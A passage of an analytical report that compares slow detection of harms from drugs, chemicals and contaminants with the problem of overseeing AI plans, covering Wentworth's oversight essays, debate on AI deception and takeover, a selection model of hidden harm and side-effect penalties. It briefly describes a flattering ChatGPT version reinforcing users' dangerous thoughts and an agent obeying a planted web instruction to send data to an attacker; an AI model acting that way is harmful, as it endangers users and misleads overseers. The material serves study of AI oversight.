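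Both intervals look shorter for newer drugs, and the researchers credit better reporting for much of the improvement in the first. Some of the apparent shortening may come from the sample's cutoff date. Suppose harmful drugs always stay on sale for between 0 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. In a sample of withdrawals up to 2014, drugs launched in 1964 will average 20 years on sale. Drugs launched in 2004 will average 5, because the sample can include only those withdrawn within ten years. Withdrawals will seem four times as fast for the newer drugs, even though the actual speed hasn't changed.

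This makes it more striking that the researchers found the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960. Faster reports did not lead to faster action either. However, they also found that more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample.

Regulators and companies often acted on thin evidence. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched since 2000, though the last group has only 26 drugs. So when a withdrawal took several years, the reason was not usually that someone was completing a large study.

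Counting only to the first withdrawal also makes the response look faster than it was, as counting to the first limit anywhere does in the table of cases. Only 43 of the 462 drugs left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. African countries withdrew fewer of the drugs than countries on any other continent. In the same team's separate analysis of 40 drugs withdrawn worldwide, the median time from first report to first withdrawal was only one year, although the longest was 43 years. Perhaps these drugs had clearer or more serious effects, which would explain both the speed and the agreement between countries.

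Reported deaths did not reliably speed up drug withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, studied 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years. That delay did not consistently shorten over six decades. It averaged 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and 4 years when patients had taken normal doses, perhaps because regulators saw overdoses as misuse. Countries can also disagree sharply about the same evidence, as they did over the painkiller metamizole. The first recorded death was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

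### Fourteen years to peak concern

Environmental contaminants have no equivalent of a drug register, so Halden counted scientific papers in *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis*. He took more than 143,000 publications on 12 contaminants, including DDT, MTBE, the disinfectant triclosan and microplastics, from a chemistry database. He defined the start of concern as the point when the yearly number of papers clearly rose above its earlier baseline, increasing in at least four years out of five and by at least 17% a year on average. The peak was the year with the most papers.

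Interest in ten of the contaminants had already peaked, after an average of 14.1 years (standard deviation 3.6 years). It then took about as long again to settle at a new level, but that figure is based on only three substances.

The 14 years run from when chemists become interested in a chemical to when papers about it peak, so they are neither a detection lag nor a control lag. Chemists' interest may begin decades after deployment. Triclocarban, an antimicrobial in soap, went unnoticed in the environment for almost half a century, until chemists had a simple way to measure it in 2004. The peak in papers is also a poor marker of control. The US Forest Service first restricted DDT near water in 1957, four years before concern began in Halden's data, and the American ban came in 1972, the same year as the peak. For trichloroacetic acid, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water, the main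 American rules came in 1998 and 2005–06, but the papers peaked in 2009. For NDMA, a carcinogen that can form when waterworks disinfect water, Halden found no apparent connection between regulation and publishing.

A rising number of papers can also mean that a substance is useful, that instruments have improved or that scientists are publishing more overall. Halden describes his 12 contaminants as a convenience sample, and he picked them partly for their importance to public health. The study suggests that scientific attention builds over a decade or more, but it does not measure how long people were exposed to a harm before anyone noticed it.

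### The cases that nobody counts

All these samples are biased toward long lags, because people chose each case for having gone wrong, and cases that go wrong for longer are more likely to become famous. Suppose half of all hidden harms come to light after 2 years and half after 30, for a true average of 16. If a harm's chance of being recorded is proportional to how long it lasted, the 30-year harms will make up 94% of recorded cases, and the average recorded lag will be about 28 years.

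Some harms are caught quickly. The European Environment Agency dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, a year after the discovery of X-rays. Other quick catches may leave no public record, as when a company notices a problem in the first months of sales and changes the recipe.

The table of cases also leaves out harms that nobody has found yet. This has the opposite effect, making lags look shorter, because some of those harms will turn out to have very long lags. If a product came into use in 2005 and its harm takes 24 years to detect, the median in the table, the case can't be added until 2029. The most recent deployment in the table is from 1999. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger. The cases show that harms from everyday products can go undetected for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how likely that is for a new product.

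To estimate the odds that a product will do harm by a route nobody had considered, researchers would need to know how many products came into use and how many of them did such harm. The data on drugs come closest to this. According to Onakpoya and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 later left the market. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* gives a higher figure for the European Union, where 42 of 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023 (8.4%) had their authorisation withdrawn. The EU figure may include medicines that companies dropped for commercial reasons.

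Withdrawing a drug is a rare and drastic step, so counting withdrawals misses most of the harms that regulators discover after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research that avoided the bias towards famous disasters by following new American drugs from the day they went on sale, whether or not anything went wrong with them. Over 25 years, a drug had an estimated 20% chance of being withdrawn or receiving a new black box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Half of the new warnings came within seven years. These results suggest that serious late discoveries about drugs are fairly common, though not all of them involve unmodelled pathways. Sometimes the trials had already hinted at the problem and later evidence made it look worse.

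Companies had to test these products on people before selling them, yet half of the European medicines were approved after trials in fewer than 1,000 patients. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a reaction among 1,000 people is compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 330. The typical number of patients has also fallen, from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years since 2017. More than half of the medicines with small trials were for rare diseases, which have few patients to recruit.

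For industrial chemicals, both numbers are poor. *Regulating toxic chemicals for public and environmental health* (Gross and Birnbaum, 2017) reports that when the United States passed its main chemicals law in 1976, it let more than 60,000 chemicals stay in commerce on the assumption that they were safe. By 2009 the EPA had used its formal powers under that law to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and those only partially, according to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*. The count reflects how much the agency had to prove, not how many chemicals were harmful. The law required it to show that the risk was unreasonable, that the benefits of a rule outweighed its costs and that no less burdensome rule would do. One of the five was asbestos, and a court threw out most of that rule. Another was PCBs, which Congress had ordered the agency to regulate.

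Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci call it untenable to conclude that most chemicals are harmless because so few have a documented disaster to their name. Data on toxicity to aquatic life exist for only 11% of the chemicals registered in the European Union, and scientists have not named most living species. If one in a thousand of the world's 350,000 registered chemicals did serious harm by an unexpected route, there would be 350 such cases, about ten times the number of case studies in the two *Late lessons* volumes. The available data neither rule out 350 cases nor show that the true number is close to that.

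### The European Environment Agency's lessons

In *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency nevertheless drew general advice from its histories. The chapter concludes that the gap between identifying a problem and acting on it was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. Adequate information often existed well before regulators acted, but it reached them too late or they discounted it. Three of the twelve lessons concern these delays most directly.

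One lesson is to expect surprises and to ask beforehand how hard they would be to undo. An assessor can check how long a chemical will persist without guessing what harm it might do. The people who approved CFCs and PCBs, for example, could not have predicted the damage, but they could have known that these chemicals were new to nature, would spread everywhere and would last for a very long time, so any problem would take many years to go away.

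It also helps to look for harm deliberately. British officials identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. They later cited the lack of evidence that cows passed it to their calves, but research on the question did not begin until 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. The agency calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Similarly, nobody systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers in the early twentieth century, although inspectors had recommended studying their death rates and the methods were available.

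The agency also advises acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for full proof, to avoid what it calls "paralysis by analysis". *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* describes a 2021 workshop where more than a hundred scientists and policy experts found that conflicting evaluations of the same evidence still delay action on chemicals such as PFOA and bisphenol A. They recommended making better use of existing data and limiting the influence of people with a financial interest.

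The advice about persistence would have flagged CFCs and PFOS, but not thalidomide, rofecoxib or diclofenac. The agency's cases also cannot show how many harmless products the same test would have stopped, because finding that out requires studying false alarms.

### The dispute over false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautionary action had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Critics of precaution had published many examples of what they considered false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms from this literature and from interviews, and checked each against scientific reviews.

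To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have imposed a measure to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume, list how they classified all 88. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

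| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were quite different. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to people. American regulators held back food irradiation for years although it was safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return on a large scale, but the disease did not. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population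 against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Only saccharin and irradiation involved limits on a product, so they are the closest counterparts to the cases in the table. The other two were mistaken forecasts of a disease.

The swine flu programme shows that responding to a false alarm can also kill people. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It appeared in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December 1976, 107 cases and six deaths had been reported. Because the disease is so rare, even this small risk was detectable within months. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong at the time, because scientists had good reasons to fear an epidemic that could have killed millions.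 One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat became clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude from the low count of false positives that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original study, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected that the study's criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real. He wrote that the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, they had accepted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the risk was real. Under criteria like these, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which would be another explanation for finding so few false positives.

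Some of the classifications look doubtful. The list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. But the mistakes do not all favour precaution, because the "jury is still out" group includes BSE and its human form, which British officials had linked to infected beef in 1996. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

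The standard of proof matters even more than individual labels. It is very hard to show with high confidence that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Their definition excludes every unresolved case from the false positives, which leaves four out of 88, or 4.5%. If all 32 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated every one, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

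Hansen and his colleagues showed that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since they include acid rain, the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Cox gave good reasons to treat four false alarms as a minimum, but he did not show how many more there were. The 88 cases came from people who were looking for mistakes, so neither 4.5% nor 41% measures how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary.

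The study also excludes alarms that led to no regulation. That is reasonable for judging regulators, but measuring how far to trust a first warning requires counting false alarms too. For example, worries that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 study of 12 children, and large studies later found no link. No government restricted the vaccine, yet vaccination rates in Britain fell. The best test would take every warning that regulators received in a particular year and follow them all for several decades, but none of these researchers started from such a list.

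## Why an overseer can approve an AI action that does hidden harm

The engineers who chose CFCs for refrigerators had good reasons, and a stricter reviewer with the same knowledge would probably have agreed with them. In August 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), published two essays on how the overseer of an AI system could make the same kind of mistake. Much of his argument applies even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

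### Trial and error needs someone to see the error

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says he thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this process works for AI alignment, so the cases to worry about are the ones where it doesn't. One way it can fail is that nobody notices what went wrong, so nobody knows to fix it.

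In his main example, he asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he puts the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have told him this if he had asked, but he didn't think to ask, and nothing in his request prompted the model to mention it. Eventually other people work it out, and then anybody can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

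More testing would not have helped, because the generator does exactly what he asked for in every test. A human inventor could have published the same design, and inventors could also learn to think harder about misuse. The AI still matters, because a human inventor at least understands the machine, whereas the person who publishes an AI's design may not. Unlike CFCs, which did their damage while everyone used them as intended, the generator does harm only if somebody misuses it.

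Another AI could tell the overseer what to ask, but the overseer may not know enough to judge whether that AI is right. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and sulphur. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and to test the claims he would have to mix explosives using a recipe from an adviser he has no reason to trust. The example is a little too pessimistic, because checking a warning can take much less knowledge than producing it. For instance, balloon flights confirmed part of the CFC theory within about a year of its publication. But specialists ran those flights, and the lord has no specialists. Wentworth adds that people outside a field are bad at telling its good experts from its bad ones, so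 hiring some would only partly solve the problem.

He uses leaded petrol as his historical case. It made engines run better, and only a test lasting decades on a large population would have revealed its harm, which was not obvious. That description fits the loss of IQ, but experts had already asked the right question about leaded petrol by 1925, so CFCs are a better example of a question that nobody thought to ask.

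Trial and error can also hide problems. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers write programs that fail without a message, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience stays the same or gets worse. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely, has the same flaw. Suppose an AI writes websites that display badly on very large screens, and all the raters have ordinary screens. The raters give the faulty sites good marks, and training makes the fault more common, even though neither the AI nor the raters tried to conceal it.

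Wentworth's argument does not establish his claim that this method is "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. The method also removes faults that raters do see, and he does not estimate how the two effects compare.

Some goals are also harder to test than others. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. Anyone can learn to persuade by trying different messages and counting votes. But counting votes doesn't show whether Bob made the right decision for himself, and an AI that learns from his approval may learn to persuade him instead of helping him decide.

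### Harm that never appears in the AI's reasoning

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on reading its reasoning, either in the text it writes as it works or, with more difficulty, in its internal computations. Wentworth's other essay, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), explains why this may reveal nothing about a harm the AI never considered. His analogy is the Hawaii chaff flower. People destroyed it unintentionally while building things nearby, and they probably weren't thinking about the flower at all.

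An AI might harm people in the same way, as a side effect of a large project that changes their environment. An overseer who searched the AI's reasoning for a plan to harm people would find none, because the AI would have no such plan. To warn of the harm, the overseer would have to predict the project's consequences independently, and the project might be very complicated.

Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions humans cause happen this way. He offers no data, but the deaths of India's vultures fit the pattern. A complete record of what farmers and vets were thinking when they gave diclofenac to cattle in the 1990s would probably not have included anything about vultures.

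Some tests of AI agents exclude this kind of harm by definition. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for dangerous behaviour that follows from innocent instructions. It counts behaviour only if the agent takes goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome and its reasoning, where available, shows this. This sensibly separates dangerous behaviour from mistakes such as clicking the wrong button, but an agent could do well on the test and still cause the harms Wentworth describes.

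### Whether the AI would have to deceive someone

Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argued in a comment on johnswentworth's post that deliberate deception is the more likely danger. People do not want an AI to seize power, so they will watch for signs of it. If they miss the signs, the most obvious explanation is that the AI prevented them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. An overseer who can read the AI's reasoning could then find this thinking. Shlegeris accepts that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, as a person building a house can ignore the ants on the site, but he considers this a much less likely route to catastrophe.

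Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. He expects advanced AI to be so much more capable than people that it would have little reason to pay attention to them. He compares people to protesters whose opponent has learned which official makes the decision and gone to persuade that official. The opponent doesn't need to deceive the protesters, because nothing they do affects the outcome.

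Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, considered an AI that still runs on computers that people watch and can switch off. Its easiest plan may involve steps that would reveal its aims, such as asking for more resources and explaining what they are for. If it chooses a harder plan that reveals nothing, it has probably considered how people would react. Shah allowed that training might already have removed the easy plans, so that the AI would show no such reasoning when it chose a plan, but then the overseers might notice their removal during training.

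These replies are convincing about an AI takeover, which people would resist if they recognised it, but less reassuring about smaller harms. A company can poison a river without seizing power or defeating anybody, and so could an AI. An AI that avoids everything its overseers would punish can still do such damage openly if they would not recognise it.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that a superhuman AI would be very good at tracking the consequences of its actions, so it would at least consider human extinction as a side effect. Wentworth replied, "Lazy data structures", a programming technique in which a computer calculates a value only when something needs it. An AI might similarly be able to predict a side effect but never do so because its task did not depend on the answer. Hobson doubted that it could tell which effects were safe to ignore without first considering them.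 The exchange ended there, and the answer depends on how future systems will plan, which neither of them could know.

### Asking the AI what will happen

Shlegeris also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of a proposed action. He expects that an AI could often answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident. A wrong answer from such an AI would probably be a lie, so deception is again the main problem.

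Wentworth doubted that organisations would reliably ask the AI. He also thought the AI might answer with whatever text usually follows such a question, regardless of what it would predict about the action. Getting an AI to report what it knows is a separate technical problem, which other commenters thought researchers might solve.

People can be happy with an outcome because they have not noticed the harm in it. In 1950 an honest adviser could have told motorists that they would be pleased with leaded petrol. Instead of asking whether people will be pleased, an overseer could ask what a fully informed person would object to over the next fifty years. That is a better question, but it helps only if the AI can work out the answer.

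The commenter William_S asked why an AI that could not answer Shlegeris's question should be able to design a generator that works. Ramana Kumar replied that engineers can measure whether a generator works and train an AI on the result, but they have no similar way to measure whether people will be happy with all the generator's consequences. This is probably the strongest reason to expect an AI's ability to get things done to improve faster than its ability to warn about side effects.

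Another commenter, leogao, divided the possibilities by what the AI intends and knows. The table adds the nearest industrial case to each.

| The AI's position | Could its reasoning reveal the harm? | Would an honest answer help? | Nearest industrial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It intends the harm | Yes, unless it hides its reasoning | Yes | None |
| It knows of the harm but does not care | Often | Yes | DuPont's unreported findings on PFOA |
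| It does not know, but could have found out | No | Only if the question makes it investigate | MTBE in groundwater |
| It could not have known | No | No | CFCs in the 1930s |

Wentworth's fusion generator falls between the second and third rows, because the model has the knowledge but never applies it to the design. In leogao's view, harms in the last row are mostly outside the subject of alignment, since a perfectly well-meaning AI would cause them too. People exposed through air or water would still want an overseer to prevent these harms.

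Lawyers already know a minor version of the case in the third row. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that does not understand the consequences of its actions and so exceeds the authority its user meant to give it. The paper also argues that training has made agents increasingly unlikely to choose a plan that *overtly* harms people when the user's goal is innocent. If so, a larger share of the remaining harms will be ones that nobody can see in the plan.

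*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on whether AI failures more closely resemble scheming or industrial accidents. The researchers gave several models the same questions and programming tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, where a model goes wrong the same way each time, and variance, where its mistakes differ between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The researchers conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

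This supports Wentworth only in part. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both from 2025 and far behind the best current systems. More importantly, an overseer can often catch a random mistake by running the task again and comparing the results. But every run may recommend releasing the same ozone-destroying gas, and the agreement will then make the gas look safer.

### Whether people would notice anyway

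Sceptics of scenarios like Wentworth's often object that most AI failures will be easy to see. If self-driving cars crash or a company's website stops working, people will complain. If an AI that is told to make money steals it, the bank will notice and call the police, and a record of the AI's actions will help them find out what happened. Sceptics therefore ask for an example of a harm that everybody would overlook for months or years.

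Social media algorithms are one possible example of hidden harm, though sceptics reply that some users must have noticed as soon as the algorithms recommended extremist videos to them. The harm could still be hidden, because users can't tell from seeing one video whether the recommendations make millions of viewers slightly more extreme on average. Similarly, doctors treating rofecoxib users saw their patients' heart attacks but couldn't tell which ones the drug had caused.

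The objection is sound for failures that are sudden, unusual and close to their cause. Most everyday software failures are like that, and so was the surge in birth defects after thalidomide. The objection is much weaker for a small increase in something common, or for harm that appears years later or affects people who never used the system. We can't tell from the industrial cases how many AI failures will be of each kind, since historians chose those cases partly because the harm went unnoticed.

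The 2025 post *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* tests Wentworth's argument in more detail, using a hypothetical AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together. The AI mostly accepts correction and shutdown, it reasons in readable language, and a large team of specialists monitors it. The question is whether the team could gradually make it fully willing to accept correction.

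The post treats the obstacles as three independent risks: a 25% chance that a sudden jump in the AI's abilities ends in disaster, a 50% chance for deception and hidden problems, and a 70% chance for confusion about what the team is trying to achieve. The chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

The post presents these numbers as tentative, and they support only its claim that the effort would probably, but not certainly, fail. If the risks are related, for instance because a more careful team would reduce all of them, the chance of success could be much higher than 11%.

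Wentworth replied that training acts on an AI's outputs and does not directly select how it thinks. Raters might reward it for appearing to search its own reasoning for faults, which may be easier than actually searching. The post's author compared this training to teaching algebra. A pupil who passes harder and harder tests might still be cheating, but at some point it is reasonable to say that the pupil knows algebra. Wentworth was not persuaded. In his experience, people who rely on an easy measurement in place of a hard one usually misunderstand how the two are related, and they would do better to ignore the easy one.

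That goes too far as a general rule. Milk teeth gave Needleman a good measure of children's past lead exposure because he knew how teeth store lead. The faulty South Pole ozone readings that misled NASA do support Wentworth's view. An indirect measurement is useful when someone understands why it should track the thing they care about. Researchers have only a limited understanding of how measurements of an AI system's inner workings relate to what they care about.

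People still disagree about how much they can learn before the first attempt on which survival depends. In the discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one commenter accepts that there will be such an attempt but thinks people can learn a good deal from earlier experiments, depending on how well the lessons carry over to stronger systems. How much early experiments can reveal about side effects depends partly on scale. The first thousand refrigerators with CFCs did no measurable damage to the ozone layer, so even close monitoring of them would not have revealed the harm.

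### What happens when an overseer picks the best plan

If an AI proposes many plans instead of one, letting the overseer choose the best may select for hidden harm. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a published result about AI.

Give each plan a visible merit M, which the overseer can judge, and a hidden harm H, which nobody sees. Measure both in standard deviations from the average plan, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected hidden harm of a plan with merit M is then ρM. If the overseer picks the plan with the most merit out of n independent ones, its expected hidden harm is

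E[H] = ρ · eₙ

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables:

eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 plans all score below x. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an integral for the expected gap between the highest and lowest values, and eₙ is half that gap. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates eₙ as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

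The table uses a correlation of 0.3. The last column shows how often the chosen plan's hidden harm is more than three standard deviations above average.

| Plans compared | Expected merit of the chosen plan | Expected hidden harm | Chance of extreme hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.7% |

The average hidden harm rises by less than one standard deviation even with 1,000 plans, but extreme harm becomes about 13 times as likely. Choosing the best plan adds no hidden harm if ρ is zero and reduces it if ρ is negative.

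Whether the choice is still worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose one standard deviation of merit raises a plan's value by a, and one standard deviation of hidden harm lowers it by b. The chosen plan's expected net value then exceeds the average plan's by (a − bρ) · eₙ. With ρ = 0.3, comparing more plans helps as long as b is less than about 3.3 times a. If b is larger, the overseer would do better on average to pick a plan at random, and each extra plan compared makes the best-looking one worse on average.

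The correlation between usefulness and hidden harm was probably high for CFCs and PFAS, because the stability that made them useful also made them last in the environment. Anyone who compared a hundred candidate chemicals for durability would have tended to choose the most persistent. Diclofenac is different, because farmers could treat cattle with meloxicam instead without poisoning vultures.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) recounts a similar case in which one version of ChatGPT learned that positive responses to users earned rewards. It became extremely flattering, encouraged some users in dangerous ideas, and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thoughts. Users liked the agreeableness that caused this harm. Nobody has measured ρ for AI plans in general, and it can't be inferred from this case.

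The number of plans, at least, is likely to grow, because an overseer can ask an AI for 1,000 about as easily as for ten. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a similar point about researchers who try many versions of an experiment and report only the best. AI makes each attempt easier, so they can try more versions.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. The strength of this effect depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the effect is weak if the gap between what people measure and what they want is normally distributed. If very large gaps are more common than a normal distribution allows, choosing the highest scores can make the true result worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign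 Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the law "strong" when the true result keeps falling towards its worst possible value, which happens in the model above when bρ is greater than a.

In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), optimising against an imperfect measure of quality first improved true quality and then reduced it. The normal model cannot reproduce this rise and then fall, because its expected result changes in a straight line as merit rises. An overseer who had checked only moderately good plans would have found no sign of the later decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that a correlation observed among ordinary outcomes may not hold among the ones that selection favours, though it adds that not every measure becomes harmful under selection pressure.

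Even with no hidden harm, the plan that an overseer scores highest will usually turn out worse than its score suggests. If the overseer's estimates contain random errors, that plan is likely to be one whose score the errors raised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this as the "optimizer's curse". An overseer can correct for it by lowering that plan's score, but no similar correction is available for a harm that does not appear in the score.

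### How far the industrial comparison goes

AI plans most resemble chemicals and drugs in what a review can miss. A reviewer checks a list of possible effects, but a plan can cause harm through an effect that isn't on the list, as CFCs did. The benefit often arrives first, so the plan looks successful while the harm builds up. Biology and chemistry also set how long the harm takes to appear, whoever made the decision. If an AI designs a solvent that causes cancer after 20 years, the tumours will still take 20 years to appear, even with better software.

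Overseeing an AI differs from these historical cases in one way that favours the overseer. In 1930 nobody could have told Midgley how chlorine destroys ozone, but an AI that has learned from the scientific literature may know enough to work out how a plan would cause harm before anyone builds anything. Such an AI could have been especially useful with MTBE, whose risk to groundwater was already known. This helps the overseer only if the AI applies its knowledge to the plan and reports the result.

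Developers can also log what an AI does. A complete log would give investigators the record of exposure that they lacked with thalidomide. It would show that an AI ordered a chemical and where the chemical went. But it wouldn't record the effects of the AI's actions, so somebody would still have to notice that fish were dying.

The people who suffer the harm may not have the log either. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that follows a malicious instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The owner of the affected system sees strange requests but may have no easy way to find out whose agent made them.

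The speed of AI systems is a serious disadvantage for oversight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that one instruction from a user may set off hundreds of decisions, so courts may struggle to decide what the user should have foreseen. AI systems can also spread far faster than refrigerators did. If a harm takes ten years to appear and use of the product doubles every ten years, the number of users will have doubled by the time the first cases appear. If use doubles every year, the number will have grown about 1,000-fold. Developers can withdraw an AI system in a day, which is impossible with a gas, but withdrawal does not undo what the system has already released or built.

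Training changes an AI system in response to its scores, so if developers train on the same test they later use to approve the system, they may remove the faults the test can detect and leave the others. A good result is then weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a chemical such as a refrigerant, which has the same properties whether or not anyone tests it.

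## How training and review methods handle effects missing from the model

Developers can train an AI system to avoid side effects, or they can review its proposals more carefully. A hypothetical case shows how far the main methods would help when the pathway to harm is missing from the model. In 1930 an AI proposes a CFC as a refrigerant for home kitchens, and its overseer knows only the science of that year. The overseer can test whether the gas burns, corrodes pipes or poisons animals. Physicists already know that ozone high in the air blocks ultraviolet light, but nobody has a reason to think a refrigerant could affect it.

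A method passes if it leads the overseer to refuse or limit the gas for a reason that does not apply to most other products. Refusing every new chemical would also have stopped CFCs, but people would have kept using refrigerants that sometimes killed them.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, traces many side effects to gaps in an AI's model of the world. One example is a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians, as its designers intended, but soaks them by driving fast through puddles. The survey distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. The car's sensors may register the splash even if nothing in its model marks a splash as bad. In 1930, observation and recognition were both missing, because no instrument could follow the gas once it had leaked.

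### Penalties on side effects

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If the reward covers only the task, the program loses nothing by causing damage that doesn't affect the task. In the late 2010s several researchers tried subtracting a general penalty from the reward when the program changed the world, so that designers would not have to list everything it should leave alone.

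*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalizing a program for making states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, the method compares how easily the program could reach it now with how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state, and the penalty is the average loss of reachability. Pushing a box into a corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box aside. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the program can get back to the baseline, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

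The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the program may stop a person from eating sushi, because nobody can reverse a meal. If the baseline is the world in which the program never acted, a program rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may afterwards put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Krakovna and her colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

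Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals and called the method attainable utility preservation. In the version that *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses, which averages over the goals, an action a in state s scores

R(s,a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no action)|

R is the reward for the task. Each of the N values Qᵢ measures how well the program could still achieve some other goal after the action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

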